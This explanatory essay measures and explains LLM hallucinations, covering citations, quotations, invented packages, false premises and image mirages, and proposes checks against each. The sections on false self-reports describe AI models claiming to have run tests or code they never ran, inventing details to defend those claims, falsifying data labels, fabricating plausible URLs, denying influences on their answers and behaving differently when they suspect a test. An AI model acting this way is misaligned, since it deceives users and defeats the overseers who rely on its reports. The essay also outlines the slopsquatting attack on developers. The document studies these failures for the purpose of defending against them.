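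Models do much better on short questions. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 with reasoning and search gets 95.1% of SimpleQA right, and that an estimated 3% of the test's answers are themselves wrong. Finding one fact with a search engine is nearly a solved problem, but writing several paragraphs in which every detail agrees with its source is much harder.

### Medical answers and research reports

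*An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of citation support in medicine, found similar results for older models. It put 800 common medical questions to seven models. The study's program, SourceCheckup, split each response into statements and checked about 58,000 pairs of statements and cited sources. Depending on the model, between 50% and 90% of responses were not fully supported by their cited sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements had no support, and nearly half of the responses contained at least one such statement.

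SourceCheckup's judge is also a language model. Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors*, which describes an earlier version of SourceCheckup with five models, reports that the judge agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is reassuring, but the comparison favors the judge, because a consensus removes some individual doctors' mistakes and so is easier to agree with than any one doctor.

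A medical statement can be correct even if the cited source doesn't support it. A model may give standard blood pressure advice from memory and cite a hospital web page about something else. The advice doesn't harm the patient, but the patient can't use the citation to tell whether it is correct.

Deep research agents search much more than an ordinary chatbot, but they are not necessarily better at citing what they find. In *Deep FinResearch Bench*, between 10% and 20% of claims could not be verified from their citations, even though many of the agents had internal procedures for checking facts. The most common reason was hallucination, as with the date of the Amazon decision. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* cites a general test of research reports, in which the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 78% for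 OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with ordinary search.

Those figures imply failure rates of 6% to 22%, lower than HalluHard's for research questions. HalluHard covers more specialized material and requires a citation for every claim, even when the model has no good source. A research agent can choose what to write about and leave out points it can't document. The rates for research agents are probably closer to what users of those products get, and HalluHard's are probably closer to what users get when they insist on details.

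*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* points out that earlier tests of research agents checked whether sources supported the claims, but not whether the cited URLs existed. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the passage in the source and the source's reliability. A report could score well on citation support by accurately repeating unreliable websites.

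### When the model has the whole document

When developers put the source text in the prompt, the model doesn't have to find it, so any remaining errors must come from how the model uses the text. Vectara, whose technology chief forecast that hallucination would be "largely solved", has published a leaderboard of such errors since 2023. Each model summarizes a set of texts, and a detection model checks each summary for anything the text doesn't support. The hallucination rate is the share of summaries that the detection model flags.

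The late-2023 range of 3% to 27% came from the first version of this leaderboard. In late 2025 Vectara replaced the test with a larger, harder one aimed at models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Rates from the two versions are not comparable, so a model with a higher rate on the new test may well be better than one with a lower rate on the old test.

The detector, like other existing ones, has limitations, so researchers working with Vectara introduced another judge, FaithJudge, in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025). FaithJudge is a language model given human-marked examples of hallucinations, which substantially improve its verdicts. It also covers question answering and converting tables into prose, so its leaderboard depends less on one kind of task.

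The FACTS grounding test (Google DeepMind, 2024) evaluates longer answers. It launched with 1,719 examples, each with a document and a request that the model must answer from that document alone. An answer passes only if it adequately addresses the request and the document supports everything in it. Without the first condition, a model could score well by copying one safe sentence. The best model at launch scored 83.6%.

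A year later, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) introduced a second version of the grounding test with better judge models, alongside separate tests of answers from memory and with search. These are the scores from December 2025:

| Model | Supplied document | From memory | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | 63.2% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
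| Grok 4 | 54.7% | 58.6% | 75.3% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 percentage points higher than its predecessor when answering from memory and 20 points higher with search, but five points lower when answering from a supplied document. The margin of error for the document scores is about two points either way, so the drop is probably real. This is one model family on one test, but it is a reason not to assume that answers will automatically stick more closely to their sources as models become more capable.

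An answer fails if it contains even one unsupported statement or doesn't adequately address the request, so a score of 69% doesn't mean that 31% of the sentences were false. If every failure came from an unsupported statement, and a typical answer contained ten statements that failed independently, a 69% pass rate would mean that about 96% of statements were supported.

These tests measure whether a summary is faithful to its source text, not whether it is true. A summary that accurately repeats an article's false claims will pass. If a summary adds the correct name of a company's chief executive, it fails unless the name is in the article. Fan and colleagues object that such tests partly measure how well a model follows the instruction to use only the supplied text. That is a fair criticism if the aim is to find out what a model knows. But the instruction is right for citations, because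 a reader who looks for the name in the cited article won't find it.

### Invented quotations

A program that has the source's text can check a quotation more easily than a paraphrase, because it can search for the exact words without judging their meaning. It should ignore differences in line breaks, hyphens and quotation mark style, and search separately for the parts on either side of an ellipsis. If it finds no match, it can display the closest passage, which usually shows whether the model changed a word or made up the whole sentence.

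Developers can prevent most invented quotations the same way as corrupted references, by not letting the model write them. The model marks where a passage begins and ends in a fetched document, and ordinary software copies the words into the answer. The model may still choose an unsuitable passage, but it can't alter the wording. If the document isn't available, the system should paraphrase or leave the point out.

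An accurate quotation can still mislead. A judge may set out the losing side's argument in one sentence and reject it in the next. A lawyer who quotes the first sentence as the court's opinion misstates the law, and somebody has to read the surrounding paragraph to detect the error. Courts see such errors regularly enough that Charlotin counts misrepresented decisions separately from false quotations.

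Placing a quotation from the source next to each claim is still useful because it lets the reader check the claim faster. The student would see "the works closed in 1890 after cheap imports ruined its trade" beside a sentence from the article about the fire, and would notice the conflict without opening the article. A judge model would also have less text to search, but its verdict would depend on whether the quoted passage fairly represents the article.

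### How often people do the same

Scholars misrepresented their sources long before chatbots existed, and medical researchers have measured how often. In their studies, a "quotation" is any statement attributed to a source, with or without quotation marks. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, estimated that 25.4% of quotations contained an error. In 11.9% of quotations the error was major, which broadly means that the source either failed to support the statement or contradicted it.

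Their later *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (2025) covered more studies and reported lower rates, 16.9% for all errors and 8.0% for major ones. The studies behind both estimates vary widely, partly because reviewers disagree about when a simplification becomes an error. Even so, about one in twelve citations in peer-reviewed medical journals seems to have a major error.

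This provides a human baseline for Ahmad's forecast of fewer errors than a person would make, at least for this kind of error. Estimates for medical papers range from 8% for major errors to 25% for all errors. GPT-4o with search was clearly worse, with 30% of its statements unsupported. OpenAI's research agent, which failed on 22% of citations, and the agents in *Deep FinResearch Bench*, which failed on 10% to 20% of claims, were within the human range. Claude with ordinary search, at 6%, was just below it. The comparison is rough because language models judged most of the machine-written reports, while doctors or researchers read the journal articles. The reports also cover different subjects and mostly cite web pages, which are easier to summarize than clinical trials.

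Even if models and people misstated sources at the same rate, the models' errors would be more harmful. An author who has read a paper tends to misstate it in limited ways, by exaggerating a result or ignoring an exception, while a model that has seen only the title may cite it for something it doesn't discuss. A research agent can also write a cited report in minutes, whereas a person produces a few papers a year, so the same error rate would produce far more unsupported citations.

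### Why long reports are rarely free of errors

A low error rate per claim can still leave an error in most reports. Suppose a report makes 30 cited claims, and each source supports its claim with a probability of 0.97, independently of the others. The probability that all 30 are sound is:

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

If 3% of citations are faulty, about 60% of reports with 30 claims contain at least one unsupported citation. With ten claims, 74% of reports would be clean, meaning that they have no unsupported citations, and with 100 claims only 5% would be. If sources supported 94% of claims, the rate Claude achieved with search, about 16% of 30-claim reports would be clean. For 90% of them to be clean, sources would have to support 99.65% of claims, which allows one failure in about 285.

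By the same formula, a medical paper with 30 quotations, each with an 8% chance of a major error, would have only about an 8% chance of containing no major errors. Readers evidently put up with this, perhaps because few check and many of the errors concern side issues. Requiring every citation in a long report to be sound would set a standard that journals don't meet either.

Assuming independence makes the result look worse than it is. Errors tend to cluster, because a model that has misunderstood one paper may cite it several times, and because some subjects are harder than others. If 30% of statements were unsupported at random, only 17% of responses with five statements would be fully supported. In SourceCheckup's results, slightly more than half of GPT-4o's responses were fully supported, so unless the responses were very short, the errors must have been concentrated in some of them.

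Reports with 30 claims and a 3% error rate average 0.9 errors each, even if the errors are clustered in a few reports. In an extreme case, nine out of ten reports would have no errors and the tenth would have nine unsupported citations. Most readers would be better off, but the reader of the tenth report would be much worse off and couldn't tell from the nine good ones that it was different.

A support check makes a clean report much more likely, even if the judge is imperfect. Suppose the judge catches 80% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, and a person then corrects the real errors among the flagged claims. The error rate falls from 3% to 0.6%, and the share of clean reports rises from 40% to about 83%. On average, the judge flags 3.6 claims per report, of which 2.9 are false alarms, so the person rereads three or four passages instead of all 30.

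## Hallucinations that no reference database can catch

Many hallucinations involve no cited source, so an existence check or a support check has nothing to look up. A model can recommend software that does not exist, answer a question that has no answer, report tests it never ran, misstate its own reasons, or describe a photograph that nobody sent. How easily developers can fix each one still depends on whether a record outside the model settles the question, whether the system can consult that record, and whether a program can compare it with the output without interpreting text.

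### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages, which are bundles of ready-made code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. A chatbot that writes code usually names the packages to install, and sometimes it makes up a name. This error meets all three conditions for an easy fix because the registry determines whether a package exists, any program can query the registry, and the check only has to compare names.

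Models still invent packages when nobody runs that check. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave five models about 40,000 programming questions each in April 2026 and looked up the package names in the two registries that November.

| Model | Package mentions that were invented | Answers with an invented package | Questions with no usable code in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
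| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention but the lowest per answer. Its per-answer rate is low largely because it returned no usable code for almost a third of the questions. About 3.1% of its remaining answers contained an invented package, which puts it in the middle of the group.

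An earlier study asked 16 models from 2023 and 2024 the same questions. Commercial models invented 5.2% of the packages they mentioned, open models 21.7%, and the best single model 3.59%. The open DeepSeek model has since caught up with the commercial ones, but the best rate has hardly changed.

Even this simple check can go wrong, because a Python package can have one name in the registry and another in code. For example, programmers install the image library Pillow but write "import PIL" to use it. Earlier versions of Churilov's study counted such import names as invented packages and relied on outdated lists of registered names. Correcting these and a few smaller errors lowered every model's measured rate of invented packages by about a fifth.

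The same confusion may explain why models invent packages. All five models invented the same 104 names, and Churilov suggests the models learned these names from tutorials and posts that call a package by an informal name. Models may also apply a naming convention to packages that don't follow it. More than half of the 104 names differ from a registered package's name by one character.

Unlike an invented article, an invented software package can become real. An attacker can ask popular models for code, collect the package names they make up and register malicious packages under those names. A programmer who follows the model's advice then installs the attacker's code, and a registry lookup doesn't reveal the problem because the package now exists. Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation coined the term "slopsquatting" for this attack, according to *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of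 Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026). Churilov puts the cost of collecting names on the scale of the study at about $1,160.

Attackers seem to have made little use of invented package names so far. Of the 2,282 names the models invented, somebody registered 25 within about six months, and one of those packages contained malware. Churilov did not inspect the code of most of the others, and defenders sometimes register such names to keep attackers out. But the models also suggested at least 23 names of packages that the registries had previously removed for containing malware.

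A lookup also misses poor substitutes for the right package. Raj and Sahu (2026), in *Names Can Hurt*, built a detector for code models that run on a user's own computer. It looks up each package name, then uses ten features of the name and its PyPI entry to judge whether the package is suspicious. Half of the names it flagged were already on PyPI as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so the lookup alone would have accepted them. One was "pil", which someone who needs Pillow might install by mistake. The models' hallucination rates were 0–10% on routine requests and 40–73% on prompts designed to provoke invented names.

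Developers can therefore stop models from recommending packages that don't exist. *PackMonitor* (2026) proposes checking package names while the model is writing them, so an invented name never reaches the user. But a model that can't finish an invented name may name a real package that does something else instead. The registry doesn't record which package suits the job or whether its code is safe, and a program can only estimate these from clues. A company can avoid much of the risk by letting its software install only packages that somebody has reviewed.

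### Questions with a false premise or no answer

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot what year Marie Curie won her third Nobel Prize. She won only two, in 1903 and 1911. A search would return many reliable pages about both, but perhaps none that says she didn't win a third. The model has to correct the false premise. Other questions have no known answer, such as what Curie ate for breakfast on the day of her first lecture at the Sorbonne.

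*AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests for language models, includes both types among six kinds of question that a model should not simply answer. The other four are questions whose answers may have changed since training, questions of opinion, questions that omit a necessary detail, and questions with unclear intent.

*Answering the Wrong Question* (2026) proposes that when a model answers such a question, it is answering a different one. If it replies "1911" to the question about Curie's third prize, it has given the right answer to a question about her last prize. This describes the error more than it explains it, but it suggests that a system could check for the error by comparing the question addressed in the model's written reasoning with the one the user asked.

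Training a model to abstain is a good remedy for questions without an answer, but only a partial one for false premises. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) describes a model trained to reply with the exact words "I don't know", which lets a program count its abstentions automatically. Answering the Curie question with those words would avoid a false date but leave the user believing she won a third prize. A better answer would say that she won only two.

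The best recent models usually object to a false premise. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a set of notes on Anthropic's April 2026 report about its Claude Mythos Preview model, Mythos Preview rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, Claude Opus 4.6 76.0% and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 56.7%. These figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, and they are not comparable with its earlier results because it had made the test harder. *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026) reports similar gains for a later model but cautions that it could not verify them independently.

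A high rejection rate is only useful if the model doesn't also reject sound questions. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) separates useful caution from a habit of declining, using multiple-choice questions about Arctic science. Each question appears once with the correct answer among the options and once with a wrong answer in its place, and the model can abstain both times. A model is too cautious if it abstains when the correct answer is available, and it is guessing if it picks an option when the correct answer is missing. Eight models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI answered each version of 194 questions three times. The test doesn't cover questions that have no known answer, since the source paper always contains the answer.

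Errors on the two Curie questions are hard to fix for different reasons. Any system with search can check a list of Nobel laureates to see how many prizes she won, but a program would first have to recognize that the question assumes a third prize, which requires judging what the text means. A search about her breakfast would find nothing, because there is no known record of it.

### False reports of the model's own actions

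A coding agent, a model that can run commands and edit files, may report "All 42 tests pass" when it hasn't run any tests. In 2025 the research lab Transluce found this kind of error in a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3, which often claimed to have run Python code although it had no tool for doing so. In one conversation it said it had used its own laptop. When users questioned such claims, it made up further details to defend them.

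OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's report on testing its current flagship model, covers cases where a model falsely claims that it completed an action, had access to a tool, verified a result or is still working in the background. OpenAI attributes most misbehavior in coding to a combination of overeagerness to complete the task and too permissive a reading of the user's instructions.

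OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on coding tasks selected to provoke false reports. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as Astra. OpenAI also gave the models a task that would normally require a web search, but made the search tool unavailable. Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as Astra. These are large improvements, but they don't show how often users receive false reports. The coding tasks weren't typical, and OpenAI left out the standing instructions that discourage deception in its own products.

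A simulation based on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff is closer to ordinary use. A monitoring program flagged minor misbehavior in 13.62% of tasks with Astra and 19.46% with Sol. Overstated confidence and premature claims of success are typical examples, but the figures also include other faults, so false reports alone are presumably less common.

The best remedy is to use an execution log. When an agent runs a command, the software around the model can record the command and its output. A program can then search the log for a test command and compare the number of passed tests with the number in the agent's report. Better still, the software can insert the test results into the report, as a program can copy a database record into a reference. In the test with the broken search tool, the software could have shown the user that no search took place.

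So all three conditions can hold for a specific claim about a command. Even o3's story about its laptop would have been easy to refute, because the system had a record of the model's tools, and none of them could run code.

Logs are less useful when a claim is vague or concerns work that needs no tool. For example, a log has no entry that could confirm "I double-checked the proof." An accurate entry can also mislead. An agent may delete a failing test before running the rest, or run tests that don't cover the code it changed. "All tests pass" is then true, but somebody still has to judge whether the logged commands show that the code works.

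### Whether a false report is a lie

A log can show that a report is false, but not whether the model made a mistake or lied. Anthropic's study of honesty training treats a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false, and it is hard to establish what a model believes from the statement alone. Halstead and Westover point out that when a model without written reasoning claims to have done something beyond its abilities, the cause could be hallucination, a tendency to please the user, or deliberate deception.

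A model's written reasoning sometimes shows whether a false output was an honest mistake. Halstead and Westover asked OpenAI's o3-mini to carry out a piece of code exactly as written and report the result. They interpret its reasoning as evidence of intentional deception. Futurism's *Scheming AI* describes a similar case involving references, in which o1-preview, an older OpenAI model, wrote in its reasoning that "the model cannot retrieve actual URLs, so should format plausible ones". It evidently made up the links rather than trying and failing to remember real pages. The model may have treated them as placeholders, so the note doesn't quite prove an intention to deceive, but a user could easily have mistaken them for real links.

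This kind of evidence is becoming less reliable. OpenAI acknowledges that honest mistakes can be hard to distinguish from strategic ones when a monitor has access only to the model's actions. Its tests also found that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehavior, and that Astra has more control over what it writes in that reasoning. A drop in visible deception could therefore mean that a model is deceiving less or that its deception is harder to detect from its reasoning.

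Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, had early access to Astra and gave it a simulated research task. Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. When asked follow-up questions, it sometimes repeated the false claims or withheld a correction. But Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest, so Apollo does not regard the low rate of misbehavior as substantial evidence that the model is honest.

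Lies and mistakes have different remedies. In Anthropic's study, the most effective ways to reduce lying were further training on general examples that discourage deception and prompts that encourage honesty. These methods can help if the model has the information to recognize that its statement is false. If the model has misread a test result, they won't correct the mistake, but a program that copies the result from the log will.

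### Explanations of why the model gave an answer

Suppose a bank employee asks a model why it recommended rejecting a loan, and the model's explanation is that the applicant's income was too low. The income may be low, but the recommendation could have depended on the applicant's address. The employee can check the income against the application, but no document records what caused the recommendation.

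A model can give a false account of its own method even when its answer is correct. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model's activity estimated the sum, while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. It had presumably learned this explanation from texts written by people, and had learned to do the calculation separately.

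Researchers without access to a model's internal activity often use hints to test its explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes the usual procedure. The model first answers a multiple-choice question. The researchers then ask the question again with an added sentence such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B", where B is not the model's original choice. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the change, and the researchers check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the hint.

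The same study disputes that an explanation must be unfaithful if it leaves out the hint. Every explanation omits something, and a model could describe its main line of reasoning accurately without mentioning what prompted it. Searching for the hint's words can also cause the opposite error, since a model may mention a hint that had no influence on its reasoning. The study used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, but the objection applies to any test that treats an omission as a false statement.

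An outright denial is harder to excuse than an explanation that leaves out the hint, because the denial is false and not just incomplete. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites earlier research in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" even though the hint had demonstrably affected their answers. It isn't clear that the models lied, because a hint might influence an answer without the model being able to report it.

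Models may also disclose some influences far more often than others. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logic puzzles with hints to DeepSeek-R1, which acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. A model that often points out bad advice can therefore appear open about its reasoning while omitting most of the help it receives. *Lie to Me* also cites a study in which reasoning models were considerably more faithful than models without written reasoning, though that study tested only one type of hint on one set of questions.

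The main obstacle is that no record outside the model shows why it gave an answer. Developers can inspect the model's internal activity, but they have to interpret it, and current methods trace only part of it. The model's written reasoning is also an incomplete record. OpenAI found that Astra can do many more tasks without written reasoning than its predecessors could, so more of the work may happen where users cannot read it.

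The best available remedy is to test the explanation. The bank employee could submit the same application with a higher income and see whether the recommendation changes, then do the same with a different address. Researchers similarly test written reasoning by cutting it short or inserting a mistake and checking whether the final answer changes. These tests show what influences an answer, but not how the model combines those influences. Often the employee doesn't need the model's reasons and can instead ask for the bank's lending rules and the applicant's figures, which a person can check.

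### Images and recordings that are missing or unclear

A patient asks a chatbot about a photograph of a mole, but the upload fails. Instead of asking for the picture, the model describes the mole and suggests it is a melanoma. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call such a description a mirage. They distinguish mirages from hallucinations because the model invents the whole image instead of a detail, but a mirage is still a plausible falsehood stated with confidence.

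Researchers removed the images from questions in 20 categories and gave the questions to models such as GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added instructions common in tests of image models, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to describe and diagnose non-existent brain scans, chest X-rays, heart traces, tissue slides and skin photographs, 200 times for each type. The model diagnosed disease more often than it reported a normal result or refused to answer, and some of its most common diagnoses were heart attacks and cancers that would need urgent treatment.

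One likely cause is that models can often answer questions about images from the text alone. Without images, four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their usual accuracy on six standard image tests. Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it scored higher than the leading image models and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. If training resembles these tests, a model can score well while making little use of the image.

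But mirages don't seem to be ordinary guesses. GPT-5.1 scored lower when the researchers told it the image was missing and asked it to guess than when they let it assume there was one. *Mirage Probes* (2026) found a trace of mirages in models' internal activity and separated it into two mechanisms, so developers may eventually be able to detect mirages from inside the model.

If no image arrived, developers don't need to wait for such methods, because the software around the model can check whether a file is attached and prompt the patient to upload the photograph again before the model answers. The failure that Asadi and colleagues measured therefore meets all three conditions for an easy fix.

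Blank and irrelevant images are harder to detect, because a program has to judge whether a picture fits the question. Miah, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *Detect Before You Leap*, tested 14 models on 19,004 samples with relevant, unrelated, blank or noisy images. The models answered without relevant visual evidence between 57.3% and 75.0% of the time. The researchers then used CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, to measure how well each image fitted its question, and withheld the answer if the match was poor. This reduced the rate to 7.5%. The detector classified 83.5% of the samples correctly.

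Developers can also train the model to decline when it doesn't have the right image. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes training that pairs each question with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and a wrong image of a different kind. The model learns to answer only when the image is the right one. Across 15 training runs on 10 different models, the mirage rate fell from 45.0–88.2% to 2.9–18.1%. Mirages from blank images disappeared, but the models also declined some questions about valid images.

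The remaining mirages came from wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's chest X-ray. A radiologist might also miss that mistake, because the image itself may show no sign of it. A hospital can catch it without interpreting the image, by checking that the patient number stored with the file matches the one in the request.

Silence in a recording can lead to hallucinations, much as a blank image can. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that OpenAI's transcription model Whisper invented whole phrases or sentences in about 1% of transcriptions, and did so more often for people who paused longer as they spoke. Software can remove long silences before transcription. Indistinct words are harder to handle because somebody has to judge what the speaker said. If even a careful listener can't tell, the transcript should mark the word as inaudible.
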